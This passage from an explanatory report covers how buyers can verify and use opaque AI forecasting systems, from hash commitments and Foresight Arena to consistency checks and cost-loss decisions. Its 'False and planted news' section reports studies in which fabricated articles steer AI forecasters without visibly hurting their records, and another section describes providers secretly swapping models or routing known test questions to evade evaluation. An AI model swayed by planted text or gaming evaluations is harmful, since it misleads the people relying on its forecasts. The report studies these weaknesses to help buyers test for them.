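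A company that receives every forecast by email has dated copies and needs nothing more elaborate. But a vendor may want to prove its record to strangers while keeping today's forecasts for paying customers. It can do both with a cryptographic commitment, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes as locking a large piece of data into a short fingerprint.

The vendor puts its forecasts in a file and runs the file through a public formula called a hash function, which produces a short string of characters. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The vendor publishes the string before the events and the file afterward. Anyone can then run the file through the formula and check that the result matches the published string.

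The file also has to contain a long random number, called a salt. Without it, a rival could work out a simple forecast from the string. If the file held only one whole-number percentage, the rival would have just 101 possibilities to try.

A commitment shows that the file existed on a certain date and that nobody has changed it since, but the vendor may have made other commitments. The tipster who wrote to 1,024 people could commit to 1,024 different files and later open only the one that proved right. The company therefore needs to limit each vendor to one entry. Metaculus disqualifies anyone who enters a competition more than once.

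The company also needs to give every forecast that the vendor fails to reveal the worst possible Brier score, 1, so that withholding a forecast can't improve the vendor's score. If missing forecasts were scored as 50% instead, a vendor that had given 90% to an event that didn't happen could improve its score on that question from 0.81 to 0.25 by withholding the forecast.

### Foresight Arena

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov run Foresight Arena, a contest that automates several of these rules. They argue that nobody can trust, license or sell an AI forecaster whose record outsiders can't verify. They work for Devnull, a Dubai company, and have an interest in buyers demanding such records.

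Each round has about seven yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, chosen for high trading volume and recent activity. Before a deadline, each AI agent submits the fingerprint of its probabilities and a salt. After the deadline, it reveals the probabilities, and a program checks them against the fingerprint. Because the forecasts stay hidden until then, agents can't copy one another. The contest stores everything on a blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers, so no single operator can rewrite the record unnoticed. The organizers pay the transaction fees, which are negligible.

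The contest also records Polymarket's prices at the deadline. It later reads the outcomes from the settlement system that Polymarket itself uses. Like ForecastBench, it then compares each agent's error with the market's, but with the sign reversed, so that higher is better:

Alpha score = market's Brier score − agent's Brier score

Suppose the market's forecast for an event is 60% and an agent's is 80%. The agent's Alpha score is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 if the event happens and 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 if it doesn't. Its average score is positive only if the true chance is above 70%, closer to its own forecast than to the market's.

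Anyone can recompute these scores from the ledger, but the ledger can't show what produced the forecasts. Each record belongs to a blockchain address, and the developer using that address could switch to a different language model, which takes one changed setting in the organizers' sample agent. A person could also type in the probabilities. Because anyone can register an address, one developer could enter a hundred agents and advertise only the luckiest. Forecasts that are never revealed receive no score, but their fingerprints stay on the ledger, so a careful buyer could count them.

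Nobody at the contest can change an outcome, but Paleka and colleagues point out that Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly. If it did so again, the ledger would preserve the wrong answer. They also cite error rates of 1% to 5% when an AI search service settled questions. At 5%, a forecaster who was always certain and always right would score 0.05 instead of 0, a bigger difference than most of those between leading forecasters. The company should therefore let either side appeal a result to someone who knows the industry.

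Foresight Arena has a public rule for choosing questions, but a curator applies it and enters the baseline prices. A company also can't use the contest to ask about a port that Polymarket's traders ignore.

The paper also contains no evidence that any AI forecasts well. Its introduction describes a working system and attributes all the results to the blockchain record, but the results section explains that they come from a simulation. The leaderboard uses the names of real models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, as labels for imaginary forecasters.

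### Tying the record to one system

The vendor can change any part of its forecasting system at any time, so it should attach a version number to every forecast and commit to a fingerprint of each version's code and instructions.

This rule conflicts with the need for a long record. Detecting a lead of 0.02 over a market requires about 440 questions. At ten questions a week, that would take 44 weeks, and the vendor will probably want to change its model before then.

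The company can shorten the retest by running the old and new versions on the same questions. Two versions of one system usually give similar forecasts, so chance has less effect on the difference between their scores. If their forecasts typically differ by 5 percentage points, instead of the 15 assumed for a forecaster and a market, detecting a score difference of 0.01 takes about 200 even-odds questions instead of about 1,760. The vendor has to keep the old version running during the retest, which may be impossible if the model's developer has withdrawn it.

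A vendor could also secretly use a cheaper model than the one it advertises. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether customers could detect this from the text they receive. Earlier research found that a trained classifier could tell different companies' models apart about 98% of the time. But when Cai and colleagues compared models with compressed versions of the same models, which cost less to run, the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking the models directly didn't help, since they gave reliable answers about their size or compression less than 5% of the time.

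A dishonest provider can also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model. The company should mix its test questions with ordinary requests and send both through the same account. Otherwise, the provider could average fifty runs for each test question and use only one run for each ordinary request.

A stronger approach is to make the provider prove which model it ran. In a zero-knowledge proof, the provider first commits to the model's parameters. With each answer, it sends a mathematical proof that this model produced the answer from the customer's question, without revealing the parameters. Checking the proof takes seconds at most, but according to Xia and colleagues, creating one for a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters takes almost 15 minutes. The models behind leading forecasting systems are probably much larger.

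Proving everything that a system writes takes longer still. Suppose ten agents write 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). One published method proves up to 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, so the proof would take almost two hours. A vendor's blog post that Xia and colleagues cite reports proving 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. At that rate, the proof would take about six minutes.

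Researchers are also trying to reduce how much has to be proved. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that reveals only the values along a path through the network. Committing to the computation takes 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof, but the customer has to download a proof almost 20 times larger. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a method in which the provider proves only a small random sample of its answers. If a provider uses the wrong model for 10% of requests, checking 50 at random has a 99.5% chance of catching it at least once. If it does so for only 1%, the chance is about 39%.

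Another option is trusted hardware, a protected part of a chip that runs the model and signs a statement identifying it. This is much faster than a mathematical proof, and Cai and colleagues consider it promising, but the provider has to install it and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many auditing methods assume access that commercial AI services don't give. A forecasting vendor that rents its model from another company can't supply the proof itself.

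Even a perfect proof would only identify the model. It would not show that the search results were genuine or that the forecast was any good.

### Checks that need no outcomes

The company can test whether a system's forecasts agree with one another long before the events resolve. Suppose a system gives a port strike a 60% chance and, in a separate conversation, gives no strike a 50% chance. If it had to trade at those prices, a bettor could charge it 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if there is a strike and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if there isn't. The bettor would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and forecasts that obey the rules of probability never allow one.

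In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether systems that break these rules less often are also more accurate. They wrote ten checks and measured a system's inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against its forecasts. One check uses conditional forecasts. If a system gives a strike a 30% chance, and late cargo a 50% chance if there is a strike, it should give a 15% chance to both happening.

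They compared the results with Brier scores on two sets of resolved questions. A positive correlation means that more consistent systems were more accurate.

| Check | Rule | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, questions from news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Chance of A × chance of B if A = chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| And | "A and B" can't be likelier than A or than B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
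| Opposites | A and not-A add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Or | "A or B" can't be less likely than A or than B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check was a good guide to accuracy on both sets, but on one of them, models that did better on the check on opposites tended to be less accurate. Some of the agreement between the checks and accuracy only reflects that better models tend to do better at everything. Scores on a general-knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with accuracy, not far below those for the ten checks combined. A second measure of inconsistency had stronger correlations, of 0.85 and 0.66. The study covered only a few models and excluded any that did worse than answering 50% every time.

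Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a closer match between consistency and accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across 15 models. They asked the models about the next day's stock returns, such as whether a return would fall in a certain range. A bettor could guarantee a profit of 0.2 cents per dollar staked against the most consistent model and 20 cents against the least consistent. Consistency distinguished 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while Brier scores distinguished only 32. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their accuracy scores. The test is also sensitive to wording, since irrelevant details in a question could make a model's forecasts ten times less consistent.

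Still, a consistent forecaster can be badly wrong. A system that answers 50% to every question passes the check on opposites. A system that gives a strike a 90% chance and no strike a 10% chance also passes, even if the true chance of a strike is 30%. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a perfectly consistent forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

Making a system more consistent doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove inconsistencies that a bettor could exploit for a guaranteed profit. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. Training a model to forecast can also make it less consistent in some ways. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), such training reduced a small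 model's overall inconsistency by 15% but increased its inconsistency between forecasts for an event and its opposite by 46%.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues, some of whom work at Bridgewater, compared several ways of repairing forecasts by GPT-5.1. A language model without special training made related forecasts fully consistent but worsened their Brier score by 4%. A model they trained for the task removed more than 80% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without access to the reasoning behind the forecasts, this model improved the score by only 2.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from comparing the reasons for related forecasts rather than from making the probabilities consistent.

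A vendor that expects these checks can pass them with a few lines of arithmetic, so the company should ask related questions in separate conversations, worded differently and days apart. Testing 100 pairs of questions would cost $1,600 at $8 per forecast, the price of the FutureSearch forecast on colds. Failing is more informative than passing. Yang and colleagues found that most models in Prophet Arena did very well on two simple checks, so passing those would hardly help the company choose between vendors.

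### False and planted news

A system can have an excellent record and still be easy to deceive. The small Eternis model described earlier followed a fabricated article five times out of six. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) later found the same weakness in models from five leading companies. When given a fabricated news article that contradicted their forecast, the models reversed 74% to 82% of their forecasts. A genuine article in the same position changed the forecast only a third as often.

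They also rebuilt two of the top systems on ForecastBench, from Bridgewater and xAI, using the published descriptions. These systems search thoroughly, which helps them forecast well but also led them to the fabricated article in about 90% of runs. They then reversed between 22% and 74% of the forecasts that the article contradicted, depending on the subject and the system. The commercial versions may have protections that the published descriptions omit.

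Average accuracy barely changed, because the fabricated articles sometimes pointed toward what really happened and sometimes away from it. Someone could therefore steer a system's forecasts without visibly affecting its track record. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found a large effect on accuracy when they always planted several articles against the system's own forecast. The Brier score of one small model rose from 0.18 to 0.37. Their models responded the same way whether an article was labeled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure blog.

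The problem also occurs outside forecasting. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), the accuracy of six leading models on general web tasks fell sharply when one plausible false article appeared at the top of their search results. The models had unlimited access to truthful pages but rarely searched further.

The company could hire a tester to run the system on a private collection of articles, with and without false ones, so that nobody has to publish anything false on the web. The vendor would have to replace the system's usual web search with this collection. The tester should also repeat the run without false articles, because 12% of one model's forecasts changed sides when Lu and Zhang ran it twice on the same clean news.

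There is no complete defense yet. Zhang and Stadie found that the strongest published protections stopped a single false article but not a larger attack. Combining the protections changed 29% of decisions when there was no attack and discarded 39% of the genuine news. One of them also requires control over the collection being searched, which a system that uses the open web doesn't have.

### Who can look inside, and who requires it

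Only someone with access to the vendor's computers can check whether employees ever edit forecasts before they go out, whether the system reads market prices, and whether the list of forecasts matches the complete log. A vendor could let an auditor check these things under a confidentiality agreement, much as Florida's reviewers read the code of private hurricane models. The company buying the forecasts should choose the auditor, because letting sellers of securities choose their rating agencies contributed to inflated credit ratings.

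Metaculus seems to come closest to verifying AI forecasters. The rules of the spring 2026 bot tournament in its *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* ban human involvement in the forecasts and limit each user to one prize-eligible bot. Developers must be willing to share either their code or a description of how the bot works. Metaculus also verifies the winners and requires them to complete a survey before paying them. This is much less than an audit, because a developer who offers only a description can leave out an important step.

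As of December 2026, no public standard or regulator appears to require this set of tests for AI forecasting systems in general. The rules for hurricane models and the guidance for banks apply only to particular uses. ForecastBench and Metaculus already supply independent questions, keep custody of forecasts and publish scores, though mostly on subjects of general interest. Commitments take little effort and are ready to use. Consistency checks and tests with planted news are research methods that a skilled tester could adapt. Proofs of which model ran are still too slow or too dependent on the provider's cooperation for most buyers.

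The company would therefore have to write these requirements into its contract. A single shipper may have too few questions or too little bargaining power, but an association of shippers could commission one test and share the results and the cost among its members.

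## How should an opaque forecast enter a decision?

By Friday the shipping manager has to reroute her cargo or leave it on course for the port, and a 30% chance of a closure doesn't tell her which. Weather scientists have a simple rule for choices like this, called the cost-loss model. A user can pay a cost *C* for protection, or pay nothing and suffer a loss *L* if the bad event happens. If the event has probability *p*, going unprotected costs *p* × *L* on average. Protection is therefore worth buying when

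*p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose rerouting costs $2 million and would prevent a loss of $10 million. The threshold is 2/10, or 20%. At 30%, leaving the cargo alone would cost $3 million on average, so she should reroute. If some of the cargo would be late anyway, so that rerouting would prevent only $8 million of the loss, the threshold would rise to 25%.

Real thresholds are often much lower. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* cites estimates of 2–5% for orchard owners, 3% for raisin drying and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. A road authority that follows the rule will save money even though it will send out its trucks on many nights when no ice forms.

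Because users' thresholds differ so much, a forecaster's overall score can be a poor guide to the forecasts' value to any one user. Richardson, of the European weather-forecasting center ECMWF, describes a test of the center's forecasts for heavy rain that fell only 2% of the time. Their Brier skill score was just 0.06, on a scale where 0 is no better than always forecasting the past frequency and 1 is perfect. But users with the best-suited thresholds got about 60% of the savings that perfect forecasts would have given them.

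### Correcting a forecast from its record

The rule works only if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Suppose the vendor has often forecast about 30%, and those events happened only 15% of the time. The manager can replace the 30% with 15% without knowing anything about the vendor's method. Leaving the cargo alone then costs $1.5 million on average, less than the $2 million for rerouting, so she should leave it.

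However, the correction needs a long record. The table compares two records in which the event happened in 15% of cases. The last column is for a manager who already had some faith in the vendor and counts the stated 30% as 20 extra cases, with the event happening in six of them.

| Record of forecasts near 30% | Plausible range (95%) | Estimate from the record alone | Estimate with some faith in the 30% |
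|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 happened | 5% to 36% | 15% | 22.5% |
| 30 of 200 happened | 11% to 21% | 15% | 16% |

With 20 past cases, the range extends far above and below the 20% threshold, and whether she reroutes depends on her earlier opinion of the vendor. With 200 cases, almost the whole range is below the threshold, and both estimates lead to the same choice.

She can also correct her threshold instead of the forecasts. *Decision-Making from Probability Forecasts using Calculations of Forecast Value* describes a method that finds the best threshold for each user from a system's past performance, whatever the quality of its probabilities. Suppose this is the vendor's full record:

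| Vendor's forecast | Times given | Events that happened | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 12 | 4% |
| 30% | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| 50% | 120 | 36 | 30% |
| 70% | 80 | 40 | 50% |

The vendor's system exaggerates every risk but is still worth using. If the manager had faced all 700 of these risks with the same costs, never paying for protection would have cost her an average of $1.69 million per decision. Taking the forecasts at face value, by paying whenever the vendor said 30% or more, would have cost $1.31 million. Paying only at 50% or more would have cost $1.17 million.

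Language models may need a similar correction. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older models 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found that they overestimated the chance of a yes by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The models had no search tools and may have seen some of the answers in training. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research mostly by Metaculus, reports that recalibrating bots' forecasts improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions.

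A standard correction is riskier than one based on the vendor's own record. Bridgewater's formula for moving forecasts away from 50% would turn the manager's 30% into 19%, just below her threshold. But the vendor may already have applied such a formula, and she would then be correcting the forecast twice. A correction based on the vendor's past final forecasts avoids this problem, because those forecasts already include the effects of every hidden step.

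### When sources share their evidence

Even if the manager knows how accurate each source is, she may not know how to combine their forecasts. Suppose an event starts with even odds, and two good forecasters each say 70%. If they relied on the same evidence, the combined forecast is still 70%. If their evidence was independent, she should multiply their odds of 7 to 3 together, which gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. She could check for overlap if she could see both methods, but she can't detect it from the two forecasts alone.

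*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) has an example with a coin whose bias could be anything. An expert who sees one flip come up heads should give heads a two-thirds chance on the next flip. If two experts saw the same flip, their combined forecast should stay at two-thirds. If they saw different flips, it should rise to three-quarters. (Multiplying the odds would give 80%, which is too high, because both flips are evidence about the same unknown bias.)

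The right combination also depends on how likely the event seemed before anyone looked at the evidence. This table shows what two forecasts of 30% are worth together:

| Chance before the evidence | Same evidence | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 62% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 30% | 16% |

If strike threats like this one close the port 10% of the time, both forecasters found reasons for more concern, and if those reasons are separate, the combined chance should be above 30%. If such threats close it half the time, both found reassuring evidence, and the combined chance falls below the manager's 20% threshold. She has four forecasts of 30%, and she can't tell from their agreement alone which row or column applies.

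The forecasts on Astral Codex Ten about halving the rate of colds by 2040 raise the same problem. The two AI systems gave 7% and 8.8%, and the human superforecaster gave 5–10%. All three almost certainly relied on many of the same facts. FutureSearch's system cited the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, 50 years of failed vaccine research and the project's budget of under $500 million, which anyone researching the question would be likely to find. The three answers are therefore closer to one forecast than to three, and an average of about 8% is more sensible than combining them as if each forecaster had started from even odds and found independent evidence, which would give an absurdly low chance of about 1 in 1,700.

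If two AI forecasts each came with a full list of sources, a user could count the sources they share. But the lists wouldn't include what the language models had learned in training, where much of the overlap may lie.

For some decisions, the exact figure wouldn't matter. Suppose a donor values halving colds at $20 billion and could give $500 million to try to achieve it. The donation would be worthwhile if its chance of success was above 2.5%, so forecasts of 7% and 8.8% lead to the same choice. An error shared by all three forecasters could still make that choice wrong.

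### Combining AI forecasts

Averaging reduces error only when forecasts differ. For any set of forecasts,

Squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the forecasts

where the spread is their mean squared distance from the average. If two systems say 30% and 50% and the event doesn't happen, their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. The average forecast of 40% has a squared error of 0.16. The difference of 0.01 is the spread. If both had said 40%, a second forecast would have added nothing.

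Language models from different companies often make similar forecasts. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which is high enough that agreement among three chatbots shouldn't reassure the manager much. But Spiro's conclusion that the models work like "a single oracle with noise" goes too far, because forecasts of the same events share some error automatically. For example, the errors of two forecasters who always answered 50% would have a correlation of 1, whatever their methods.

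In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at Mantic, which builds forecasting systems, tested how best to divide five forecasts per question among AI models. They tried 101 combinations of five models on 113 past Metaculus questions, and the best one used four different models. Grok 4 was the third most accurate on its own, but leaving it out lowered the combined score by 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. The researchers chose and scored the best combination on the same questions, so the exact mix may not do as well on new ones.

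A user can also make sources more independent by giving them different evidence. Xu and colleagues cite research in which giving each AI agent different documents prevented herding and led the agents to revise their forecasts more substantially. The manager could give one system the union's statements and another the port's shipping data, then compare the answers.

Statisticians often push an average forecast away from 50% to account for the separate evidence behind it. Groups whose members have already shared what they know need less of this adjustment. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) finds that the average of a superforecaster team often needs little or none, because its members are knowledgeable and work together.

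If two sources have forecast the same questions before, a user can estimate how to weight them without seeing either method. Alur and colleagues did this with Bridgewater's system and the prices on a large prediction market, using 1,610 forecasts on 322 past markets. The market scored 0.111 and the system 0.126, where lower is better, but a mixture of about two-thirds market and one-third system scored 0.106. The less accurate source still helped because its errors were different. With those weights, a market price of 10% and a system forecast of 30% combine to about 17%, and the manager would leave her cargo alone. On an easier set of questions, where the system beat the market, adding the market price didn't help.

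### How much weight should a person give an AI?

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argues for "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". Whether a person adds anything depends on how accurate the person and the system each are and how similar their errors are. Suppose the manager's forecasts are typically 20 percentage points from the true probability and the system's are 10 points off. If their errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average gives the system 80% of the weight. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the most accurate choice is to use the system's forecast alone.

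People usually give advice less weight than that. Önkal and colleagues cite a 1997 finding that people move 20–30% of the way toward advice. People seem to move further when the advice comes from AI, at least in some experiments. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), forecasters gave a weight of 0.65 to a company's AI and 0.55 to a personal AI or a human expert, though the differences could be due to chance. When they saw forecasts from both AIs, they gave about a third of the weight to their own first guess. Their final forecasts were more accurate on average than their first ones. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found that most people choosing pension investments moved in the direction an AI recommended, but many also made changes it hadn't suggested.

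When an AI's quality is unknown, it is reasonable to keep some weight on one's own judgment. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) worked out when a person in that position can be certain to gain, on average, from using an AI's forecasts. This is possible if the AI has at least some minimum accuracy and its errors tend to run in the opposite direction from the person's. If the errors run in the same direction, a guaranteed gain requires a more accurate AI or a less accurate person. When they compared human and language-model forecasts, the errors mostly ran in the same direction. Telling the model to look for factors that others had missed reduced the overlap but didn't reliably remove it. But someone who knows how the AI's past forecasts compared with their own and with the outcomes can benefit from almost any new information it provides.

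How people use the AI may matter as much as the weight they give it. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) asked small teams in Berkeley to forecast live Polymarket questions, some with a language model and some without.

| Forecasters | People | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
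| Used the AI to check a prior guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI models alone | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The people who used the AI to check a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Ming suggests that the AI reinforced their opinions instead of challenging them. But this was a pilot study with very small groups, and Ming sorted people by how they had worked rather than assigning them a method. The nine best forecasters also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so they might have done well with any approach.

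Alexander describes his own difficulty in accepting AI forecasts. He asked the same two systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, which his movement was spending heavily to bring about. They gave it 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside what they forecast well, and admitted that he was rejecting their forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his views. His reason has some support, since superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, but that record may not apply to a treaty, which is a political event. His exception would have been more credible if he had decided which subjects to exclude before he saw the forecasts.

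### Stakes, second chances and reasons

The cost-loss model assumes that the user cares only about average costs over many decisions. If a $10 million loss would bankrupt the manager's company, she might treat it as a $20 million loss. Her threshold would then fall to 10%, and she should reroute even at the corrected 15%. Using the model also means putting a number on every loss. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, accept that this includes human suffering when a governor decides whether to evacuate a coastal city.

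Track records are least useful when the stakes are highest, because even a small chance of disaster then justifies protection. Suppose a disaster would cost 100 times as much as protection against it, so protection is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 1%. A vendor has forecast a chance below 1% on 100 similar occasions, and no disaster followed. The true chance could still be as high as 3%, so this record isn't enough to justify going unprotected. Without other evidence, such as an engineer's inspection, the user should pay for the protection.

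A manager who can wait needs less confidence in today's forecast. Suppose she could reroute on Tuesday for $2.5 million instead of on Friday for $2 million. The contract talks end on Monday, and she expects the chance of a closure to become either 55% or 5%, with equal probability. If she waits, she will pay $2.5 million half the time and accept an average loss of $0.5 million the other half, for an overall average of $1.5 million. Waiting is cheaper than rerouting on Friday, even though today's 30% is above her threshold. But she can only work this out if she knows that the forecast depends on the talks, and she can't learn that from the 30% alone.

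If other people have to act on a warning, too many false alarms may lead them to stop complying. With a threshold of 20%, up to four out of five warnings may be false even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, modify the cost-loss model to account for this loss of compliance. A port authority that warns hundreds of shippers may therefore need a higher threshold than a single shipper who acts alone.

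Requiring a person to approve each decision is a weak safeguard when that person can't see the method either. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment in which human monitors were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate. A reviewer is more useful when they have information the system lacked, such as something they learned in a phone call from the union.

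Some decision makers owe others an explanation, as the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis did. For a commercial decision, the forecaster's track record can be part of that explanation. The manager could tell her directors that she left the cargo alone because events the vendor had put at 30% happened only 15% of the time, which they could check. If a port authority closes a terminal and has to justify this to the workers who will lose their shifts, it needs reasons about the terminal itself. It could still use an opaque forecast to decide when to start looking for those reasons.
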